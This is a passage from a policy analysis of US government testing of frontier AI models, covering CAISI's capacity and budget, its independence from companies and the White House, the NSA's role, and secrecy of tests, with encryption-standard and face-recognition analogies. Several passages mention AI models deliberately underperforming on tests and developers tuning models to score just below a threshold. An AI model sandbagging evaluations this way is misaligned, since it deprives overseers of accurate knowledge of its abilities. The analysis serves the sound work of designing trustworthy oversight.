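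UK AISI instead hired people away from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. A permanent employee has less reason to please a former employer than someone on loan who expects to return. UK AISI also doesn't seem especially timid in its published work, such as its report on Claude Mythos Preview. But that is weak evidence against capture, because a company may welcome a government calling its model the most powerful yet.

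As that example suggests, company experts may have reasons to overstate a model's danger as well as to understate it. A developer that wants to release a model gains if testers find it harmless, while one seeking investors or military contracts may gain if they find it powerful. Some of the survey's respondents worried more about hype than about hidden dangers. An agency that checks only whether tests are too lenient could therefore miss one that exaggerates what a model can do.

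Experts borrowed from companies do the most damage when they decide what a result means. Whether a model can complete a hacking task is mostly a technical question, but deciding whether a jailbreak is minor or a level of risk is acceptable depends much more on the judgements people bring with them. It would be sensible for company staff to help get the best performance out of the model, and for government staff to score the results and decide what they imply. CAISI may be too small to divide the work this way, because the only person who understands a new model's quirks may also have to write the report.

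In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier that year, so politics may have mattered more than any fear of industry capture. Fall resigned after a few months. The episode suggests that ties to an AI company can keep an expert out of government testing.

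### Relying on the companies' computers and money

A tester can also depend on a company without employing anyone from it. When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer supplies the computing power. It may also be able to see the test questions and limit how long the model works on each one. A low limit would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer could also train its next model on the questions.

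For many tests, a contract can deal with these problems by guaranteeing enough computing and barring the developer from keeping the questions. But testers can't type a secret nuclear question into a company's ordinary servers, and without the weights they can't independently retrain a model to check whether it is doing badly on purpose. For these tests the government needs its own secure computers, or at least those of the national laboratories. The June memorandum told the Energy Department to support plans for high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range", but America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) says that shortages of classified computing already delay or end government AI projects.

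Private donations would create another kind of dependence. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would set up a NIST Foundation so that industry and philanthropies could fund, for example, fellowships at CAISI. The money might bring in good people quickly, but if OpenAI paid for the fellow who tested its model, even an accurate result would be hard to defend. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring company donations to go into a common fund and letting NIST alone choose the fellows, but testing would still depend partly on donors who could stop giving after an unwelcome result.

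OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A skeptic might suspect that the company expects CAISI to be lenient. OpenAI could equally want a competent civilian tester because the alternative is the NSA, whose methods and thresholds are secret. A company that believes its models are safe has good reason to want a tester that can accurately determine whether they are.

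### What more capacity would cost

The main proposals to expand CAISSI differ in size mostly because they give it different jobs.

| Budget or proposal | Yearly cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's current allocation | $10 million | A small office that is not hiring |
| House bill reported by FedScoop | $20 million | A permanent legal basis and twice the current allocation |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
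| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing and more work on Chinese models |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | All the relevant duties in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| FAS's "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, secure computing and emergency warnings to the president |

IFP's full version would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter. It includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and tracking AI progress. Computing is budgeted at 8 percent of the combined cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million a year. By the same arithmetic, the full version would employ about 185 people and the limited version fewer than 60.

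That estimate may be too low. IFP assumes that most evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so staff can move on to other work. But UK AISI's hacking tests were already becoming too easy for the latest models in 2026. Laboratory trials of uplift would also be expensive to repeat for each new generation of models. On the other hand, IFP expects other agencies to share some of the work, especially on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

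FAS's plan costs more to start because it includes the highly secure facility. It could begin with existing Energy Department computers and expand later, but reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months even if the plan stayed on schedule. CNAS recommends funding CAISI "sufficiently" and making it the lead agency for AI risks. Members of both parties support a larger budget. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed an amendment for that amount, which Obernolte withdrew because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

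### Whether money would be enough

With a budget of $80 million or $100 million, CAISI could pay for more computing, keep two people trained on each important test, and repeat a surprising result before anyone acted on it. A tax inspector can check a bank's accounts without being able to run the bank. Similarly, CAISI's testers wouldn't need to know as much as the companies do, only enough to notice when a developer's claims about its model don't fit the evidence.

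But money can't buy everything the companies know. When an engineer leaves a developer for the government, her knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months, so CAISI has to keep hiring or keep learning from developers. CNAS warns that voluntary sharing may become less reliable as it costs companies more, and wants officials to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. It also asks Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, who could tell testers what their employers had left out.

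Money also does little to bring the government's own experts together. According to IFP, CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected partners. If a nuclear scientist, a hacker and a statistician work in three different agencies, a tester can make little use of them without getting them into the same secure room during a 30-day review. The TRAINS taskforce exists to make this kind of joint work possible, but its members also have jobs in their own agencies.

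Good people also won't stay in an office that keeps losing its leaders. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", and many might accept lower pay for two years of interesting work. They are less likely to come if they expect a new director every few months, or think a past employer could count against them. Congress could make the office more secure by writing it into law, which the America First Policy Institute wants as protection against political turnover.

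Finally, outsiders need a way to judge the experts' competence. FAS proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the centre's effectiveness after three years, and that the National Academies study its scientific rigour. The National Academies set an encouraging precedent with their polygraph study, when they told security agencies that a favourite test did not work well. After three years, however, many of the AI tests under review would be obsolete. A smaller yearly check, in which outside specialists repeat a few evaluations and look for abilities the government missed, would better show whether CAISSI's current staff can do the job.

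## Independence from the companies tested and from political leaders

A tester is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can control what the tester finds or reports. Those with a stake include the developer, its rivals, politicians who have promised to leave the industry alone or to get tough with it, and agencies that want to use the model.

People with a stake in a test can influence it if they control the testers' appointments, budget, research questions or publications. They can choose agreeable testers and dismiss awkward ones, cut funding after bad news, steer testers away from abilities that would be inconvenient to measure, or release only the welcome results. A buyer may also have a stake, because it may want the product judged safe or want to keep it from everyone else. Just one of these forms of control can be enough to undermine independence. For example, a hospital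 inspector with a secure job and her own budget still isn't independent if the hospital's director decides which of her reports are published.

### Who controls CAISSI

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials may now also answer to the White House. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, two former government officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

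According to an account relayed by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help him manage the unit. They were Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three senior CAISSI officials bound for the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

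That is a reasonable motive, because testers who find something alarming need to reach people who can act on it. But testers can brief the White House without working for it. If they do work for it, officials there can tell them what to test next and what to leave out of the report. If the arrangement is also informal, Congress may not know whom to question when a finding goes unreported.

The arrangement was also unstable. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Cairncross was on his way out by 20 November. His acting replacement is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. If the October plan still holds and she inherits his role in it, one of the two people overseeing the civilian testers would come from a department that has labelled Anthropic a security risk.

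CAISI's independence is weakest in the appointment of its director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher, to lead the centre and then dropped him. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal. If the Post is right, officials objected to one particular company, whereas a rule against hiring anyone who had recently worked for any developer would be a fair protection against capture. When his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November NIST's director was still filling in, and a temporary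 head is badly placed to defend a result that the commerce secretary dislikes.

CAISSI does better on financial independence, since its budget comes from the government rather than from developers' fees. But it has few protections against the government itself. In early 2025 the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, most of them recent hires. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* points out that almost everyone at CAISSI's predecessor was probationary. The staff there were not fired, but they learned how easily they could be.

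Elected leaders have some proper role in **deciding what the centre tests for**, and its remit has shifted with the administration. The power to **stop publication** is harder to defend. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the president's new order. NIST still published a report on July's test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If the pause covered only American models, it hurt the centre's independence more than a complete pause would have, because readers would see the weaknesses of foreign models and nothing about domestic ones.

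### The Pentagon as Anthropic's customer and opponent

The government also buys the models it tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year illustrates how the government can confuse its roles as buyer and judge.

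Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all of his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out some uses, including fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to change them. Around the start of March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) says is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the dispute went to court. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex".

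In April, Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately verify this. If the report is true, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk while one of its agencies relied on the company's best model. In June the NSA gained the power to label frontier models, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

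The government was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the tester of its models. A customer might want a model cleared for use, or might want to keep the best version for itself. An opponent in court gains from evidence that the company's products are dangerous. These interests shouldn't affect a test, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

Some evidence suggests that the feud contributed to the June order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". But the two sides had started talking again in April, and officials also restricted OpenAI's next model in June. Revenge is possible, but the public record doesn't establish it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that passing the government's review may depend at least as much on good relations with officials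 as on safety. Even if this is wrong, a company that believes it will put effort into lobbying instead of better safeguards.

The government can't recuse itself when it has a conflict of interest with an AI company, but officials who negotiate contracts with the company or fight it in court could stay out of decisions about its models. The Commerce Department needs a similar separation. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick signed the June order, oversees the civilian testers, and within a week of signing it was leading talks at the G7 about expanding access to advanced models. His order also rested on a warning from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

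### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining the two jobs leaves nobody outside the agency with the technical knowledge to catch errors.

The order's text in the Federal Register leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, a phrase that could mean setting the threshold, labelling a model or both. The director has this role although the order spreads some of the work across three departments, an arrangement CNAS (2026) criticised as a "three-headed hydra".

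Many agencies both write and apply a standard. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, sets rules for drug trials and decides which drugs to approve. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, says this is tolerable in fields such as medicine and car safety because of some mixture of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. Once an agency has published its standard, it can't easily apply it differently to one company.

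The NSA could lower its secret threshold after seeing a model's score. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and a model from a company that officials distrust scores 57. If officials lower the threshold to 55, the company may learn only that its model is now covered. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this. It could avoid suspicion by giving the threshold to the congressional intelligence committees before it tests a model and explaining any later change to them.

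The NSA's third job, breaking into foreign networks, is a bigger problem. A model that finds unknown software flaws would help the agency do that job, but releasing the model widely would help defenders repair flaws the NSA might want to use. The agency could therefore gain from a finding that delays the model's public release. It also defends American systems, which gives it a reason to want the flaws fixed, and the order calls for limits on what the government may do with a model during early access. But the NSA would still have its own interest in the products it judges.

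Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that security agencies have expertise, but say the agencies also lean towards secrecy and central control and have traditionally played little part in domestic regulation. The NSA's knowledge of hacking is a strong reason to let it design and run tests, but a weaker reason to let it make the final judgement. This is why the Federation of American Scientists wants research centres without developer funding to act as assessors.

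### Two encryption standards

The NSA has had a conflict of interest like this before. NIST sets the encryption standards that federal agencies use for unclassified data, and companies around the world often adopt them. The NSA advises NIST on those standards, but its job also includes breaking codes.

Secret help from an agency with a conflict of interest can attract distrust even when the help is good. For example, NIST's predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA, and kept the reasons for part of the design secret at the NSA's request. Outside cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. In the 1990s they learned that the unexplained part protected DES against a method of attack that outsiders had not discovered in 1977. But they had been right to complain that the key was too short, and the NSA had pushed for a short key.

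NIST replaced DES through an open competition. In 1997 it published its criteria and invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher with its full design. Fifteen entries qualified. Cryptographers, including the rival teams, spent two years attacking them and comparing results at public conferences. NIST narrowed the field to five, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael and published its reasons. Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects web traffic, phones and bank records across the world. Bruce Schneier, whose team had designed a losing finalist, praised the process.

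The NSA took part in this competition too, by reviewing the finalists. But it had not designed any of them, and many others reviewed them as well. To plant a flaw in AES, the NSA would have had to hide it from rival teams who were eager to find one.

The other case went badly. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which computers need for making secret keys. The NSA had put forward one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which the standard supplies. In each round it does two calculations, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

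output = x(s × Q), with 16 bits removed

next s = x(s × P)

An outsider who sees the output can't normally work out s. But suppose someone chose the points so that P = d × Q, and kept the number d. That person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, recover the point s × Q, and multiply it by d. This gives s × P, and so the next secret number, because:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

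From then on, the person can predict every number the generator produces, and therefore any keys made from them.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, without accusing anyone of having used it. Emails that came out later suggest that people working on the standard had already worried about Q. When a NIST scientist asked in 2004 where Q came from, a colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating it, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST kept the generator in the standard.

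In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Times reported that the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in the generator. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and later removed it from the standard. The damage spread beyond the generator, which few experts had liked anyway, because people now had to ask what else NIST had accepted from the NSA.

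NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review its work. The panel concluded in 2014 that NIST could take the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise of its own to assess that advice and reject it. In 2016 NIST published a fuller account of how it develops encryption standards, and committed to openness and worldwide acceptance. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires. Also in 2016, NIST invited designs for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and again let cryptographers from many countries attack the entries in public. It issued the first resulting standards in 2024.

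Trust in the NSA itself was slower to recover. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two ciphers that the agency had designed, after experts from several allied countries objected. Many of them objected because they distrusted the agency, not because they knew of a way to break either cipher.

NIST, a civilian agency, has the final say on encryption and consults the NSA, but even that arrangement failed when NIST deferred too much to the NSA. For AI testing, Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA in charge and gives NIST a minor part. Giving CAISSI the final say would not be enough, because an office of about 30 people might defer to the NSA as NIST did in 2006.

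The comparison has limits. Cryptographers had years to examine AES, whereas officials may have 30 days with a frontier model. AES stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a hacking test can become useless once its tasks are public. The government could still hold an open competition for test methods, scoring rules and sample tasks, and keep the real tasks secret. Outsiders could then look for faults in the method before anyone used it against a particular company.

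### Keeping independent experts under democratic control

Protecting experts from political leaders may also make them less accountable to voters. Deciding which dangers deserve attention involves political values, and people who choose to work in AI safety may worry about AI more than the public does. If one president fills an office with these experts and a law then protects their jobs, the next president could be stuck with a policy that voters rejected. This concern had some influence in Washington in early 2025, when many people apparently believed that the US AI Safety Institute was helping to make AI "woke". Hyperdimensional found nothing in the institute's publications to support that belief, but it still threatened the institute's future.

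Distance from political leaders can also make a tester less effective, because its work won't make anyone safer if the White House ignores it. Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Elected leaders can set policy without controlling the test results. They can decide which dangers to test for, how much to spend, how much risk to accept and whether to restrict a model, and the testers then report what the model did. American car safety works roughly this way, with government researchers crashing cars into walls and publishing the data while officials set the standards. In the polygraph dispute, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed in April 2003 to keep screening employees despite the National Research Council's findings. He was entitled to do so, but he could not rewrite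 the study, and Congress and the public could see which findings he was setting aside.

Policy and results are hard to keep separate, though. If a president orders tests only for hacking, there will be no official finding about pathogens. A president can also shape public opinion without changing any scores, for example by ordering tests of Chinese models in an election year and of American models afterwards. Leaders should therefore give their instructions in writing before testing starts and apply them to every comparable model. If a secretary wants to release a model against the testers' advice, or block one the testers consider harmless, the secretary should sign a decision saying so and leave the finding unchanged.

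Rasser proposes legal protections for the testing agency: fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, protected funding from Congress, mandatory unclassified findings, and conflict-of-interest rules that include a waiting period before officials move to industry. To keep the agency accountable, he proposes reviews by the Government Accountability Office and legal authority that expires unless Congress renews it. He argues that any risk of capture would be "strictly less" than under a system in which outcomes depend on personal contacts between chief executives and cabinet secretaries.

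Giving an agency both legal powers and leaders protected from dismissal goes too far, because the agency would do more harm if an industry captured it and would be harder to fix. The protection might also be unconstitutional. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, so a fixed term might not protect the head of a powerful AI regulator. An office that only tests models and reports the results would have a better chance of keeping such protection, because it would have much less power. This is another reason to separate the people who test a model from those who decide what to do about it.

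The president could order much of this separation immediately, but he or his successor could cancel it just as quickly. Only Congress can make the protections last when a president wants to suppress an embarrassing result.

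## Secrecy: whether people can trust tests they cannot see

A government can keep six things about an AI test secret: the questions, the methods, the threshold, the scores, the reasons for any decision that follows, and the fact that the test took place. In a school exam, only the questions are secret. Pupils know the syllabus and the pass mark and get their grades, so few think it unfair that they can't see the questions beforehand. American officials have withheld each of the six at one time or another, and each kind of secrecy needs its own justification.

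### The case for secrecy

A published test can help attackers. A hacking task may contain a working attack, and a report on safeguards may contain a jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet. Questions that look harmless can also help them. If testers work out which laboratory steps most novices fail at, a novice can learn from their questions where he will need help before he starts.

Published questions also leak into training data. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests how much this can matter. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 60.7, and GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked questions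 may explain the wider gap on the private test, but PortBench also involves a different kind of work, rewriting programs in another language.

Tests can also reveal what an agency knows. If the NSA checks whether a model can find a particular software flaw, anyone who reads the test learns that the NSA knows about the flaw. A foreign intelligence service that had been using the flaw, or was vulnerable to it, could then change its plans.

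These reasons are much better for some of the six items than for others:

| What officials could withhold | Would publication help attackers? | Would it spoil later tests by leaking into training data? | Would it reveal what agencies know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Yes, if they contain attacks or recipes | Yes | Yes, in classified subjects |
| Methods | A little | Hardly | Sometimes |
| Threshold | A little, and developers could aim just below it | No | Possibly |
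| Scores | Before release, they show which model is worth stealing | No | Rarely |
| Reasons for a decision | Only if they describe a flaw nobody has fixed | No | Yes, if they rest on intelligence |
| The fact of a test | Hardly, once the model is out | No | Rarely |

The threshold is the hardest part of a test to make public, because a developer who knows that the limit is 60 points could tune a model to score 59. Banking regulators have the same problem. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and some customers split large deposits to stay under that figure. Congress made the splitting a crime and left the figure public. A government could likewise publish its AI threshold and penalise developers who make a model underperform on purpose, although deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than split deposits.

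Secrecy about scores is easier to judge. Once a model is on sale, attackers can learn little from its score that they couldn't learn from the company's own advertising. Officials may need to hide a test of an unannounced product to protect the company, but only until the launch. In the meantime, they could publish yearly totals, as American intelligence agencies already do for some kinds of secret surveillance.

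### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal reported the pause in CAISI's public reports a week after Trump signed the June executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about which office was in charge. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but that does not justify stopping CAISI from publishing.

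On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking them to let CAISI publish again. In the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd based his case on competition with China. He argued that published findings help American researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". Budd, a member of the president's own party, thus accepted the need for some secrecy but objected to a general halt.

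CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, describes each test, identifies the private ones, and gives margins of error and the settings CAISI used. It also includes scores for named American models, which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards off. One of the tests is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Because the government has published these results, it can't easily argue that such scores are always too dangerous to release.

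Two weeks later CAISI was less open. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated company network. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps, but the assessment does not name them or explain why not. Readers therefore can't tell whether the newest U.S. model was among them.

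Publishing test results also lets outsiders question differences between them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint assessment. A difference in setup could explain the gap, which is too small to change either document's conclusion.

All three model evaluations NIST has listed since June cover Chinese models, so it is unclear whether officials ever lifted the instruction for American ones.

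### The framework that nobody published

The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark, but not the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) lists who had seen the framework and when companies would start using it among the details still missing. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified things "to everyone".

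On 4 August the White House took companies through the text of its AI model evaluation framework at a private meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, so researchers, legislators and allied governments would have to guess at them. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House's motive was national security, avoiding outside criticism, or something else.

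Some of the contents leaked the same day. Sources told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A hacker would learn almost nothing from either provision. The rules for storing unreleased models might help a spy, but the White House could redact those and publish the rest.

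Secrecy also favours the companies that get to see the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 9 September 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open models, did attend the August meeting, as did some smaller companies. Open-source developers also have less at stake because the framework reportedly exempts their models, though they would presumably want to read the exemption themselves.

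CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the text was still unreleased, and the White House appears not to have released it by early December. This is the hardest of 2026's secrets to defend. The framework is a set of procedures, so it contains no test answers for a model to memorise, and publishing most of it would reveal nothing about what the NSA knows. Keeping it secret leaves officials free to offer different companies different terms, which a company's rivals would fear.

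### Hidden photographs and public scores

NIST's face recognition tests are good evidence that people can reasonably trust a test without seeing all of it. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* traces the programme back to 1994 and describes it as voluntary and open to developers anywhere in the world.

NIST first publishes a plan for the test. In April 2012, for example, it released the plan for its next round and invited public comments on a draft of the technical rules for submitting software. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. NIST doesn't publish the photographs, but it does describe them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan) lists reasonably good police mugshots, poor webcam images from similar settings, and middling-quality visa photographs. NIST then publishes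 the results under each developer's name, as it did in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), which added eight developers' algorithms.

The tests now run continuously, but NIST lets a developer submit to the main ones only once every four months. This limit makes cheating harder, because a developer who could submit every day might learn about the hidden photographs by making small changes to its submissions and watching the score.

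Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the test covered more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers. Two Chinese companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk, led several categories, even though the Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, had put both on its trade blacklist. That makes it hard to accuse the test of favouritism.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its first places in NIST's latest test, including one on a set of 12 million people's mugshots. That is weak evidence of acceptance, since winners rarely complain. Many developers who didn't win kept submitting new versions even though they could not inspect the test's photographs, which is better evidence.

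Keeping the photographs secret did hide a problem, though. Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes concluded that NIST was using pictures of exploited children and visa applicants without their consent, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. They relied on public documents and on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified records. Researchers would therefore be much less likely to find a similar problem in a classified test.

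AI developers also have more to lose than face recognition companies do. A poor score may lose a face recognition company customers, but NIST has no power to take its product off the market. The programme therefore doesn't prove that a company would accept a hidden test that delayed its most important release. It does show that a test with hidden questions can be widely trusted if the tester publishes the methods and scores, but it doesn't support hiding the methods, threshold and scores as well.

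### NIST's new platform

In July 2026, while the White House was finishing its unpublished framework, NIST launched a platform for other kinds of AI that works much like the face tests. In the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), some participants supply unpublished datasets and others supply models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the data. NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard showing each model's name, its score and the uncertainty in that score, along with the dataset, task and scoring method used.

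AITE is still small, having begun with three tests and results from a single model. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the first tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not measure a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's score on these tasks may not predict how it performs on new ones. The platform protects its data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material below the level of official secrets. It could perhaps host hidden questions about ordinary laboratory work, but not questions about bomb design.

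Hidden tests also need fresh material, and NIST's fingerprint programme offers one useful way to provide it. In March 2026 ELFT (2026) announced that it had added more than 2,000 unpublished images of fingerprints left on objects, run every active algorithm on them, and updated all the report cards. The images came from a project by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, which also produced a public database for researchers. An AI tester could similarly publish sample tasks, keep the rest secret, and retest older models whenever it adds new tasks.

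Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants CAISI to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified process. Taylor, who helped set up CAISI's predecessor, responds to the worry that publication would guide attackers by noting that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public. This is a good argument for publishing test methods but not test questions, which are closer to a cipher's secret key. Taylor also suggests starting with biodefence, where some questions would be among the least safe to publish.

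### Letting in a few outsiders

When officials can't publish test materials, they can show them to outside specialists with security clearances. The specialists would read the tasks, the scoring code and the transcripts, rerun some of the tests, and check whether the official finding follows from the score. They would then publish a short statement of what they checked and whether they agree with the finding.

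In 1993, the US government let five outside cryptographers study Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed for the Clipper chip. The chip would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials with legal authority decrypt them. The cryptographers reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Their verdict has held up well. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics soon broke a version with one of its 32 rounds removed, but they found no practical way to break the whole cipher.

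The chip failed despite the review. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip that defeated the feature letting officials decrypt calls. The cryptographers had reported on the cipher, but the weakness was in another part of the system. Many people also rejected the chip because they did not want the government to hold keys to their calls, and a report on the cipher's strength couldn't change their minds.

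Review of AI tests by people with security clearances would probably satisfy legislators and other security agencies, who already rely on such arrangements. Independent researchers would be harder to convince, because they would get a colleague's verdict without the evidence. It would help if a body such as the National Academies chose the reviewers, and if the agency could remove secrets but not criticism from the reviewers' statement. The public still wouldn't see the tests, and would have to trust reviewers it had probably never heard of.

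### Publishing a summary first and the details later

An agency could publish a short summary of each report on a fixed date, giving the model's version, the kinds of task, the score with its margin of error, and whether the score crossed the threshold. It would publish the full report months later unless a named official signed a statement explaining why the report had to stay secret.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a summary can be published quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published it a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline for making the model's weights public. They said that one of the overall estimates rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and listed ways their simulated network was easier than a real one. Businesses could use this information immediately, even though they could not repeat the whole test.

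Delaying publication works best for tests of hacking ability. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and an attack is much less useful once the software is fixed. But instructions for growing a dangerous virus could remain dangerous for decades, so a biology tester might never be able to release the full report.

Summaries would give customers, legislators and the public most of what they need. Researchers would have to wait for the details, sometimes until the model was obsolete. Officials could also mislead everyone by leaving awkward results out of the summaries. This would be harder if they had to use the same form for every model and had published it before testing began.

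### Telling the developer

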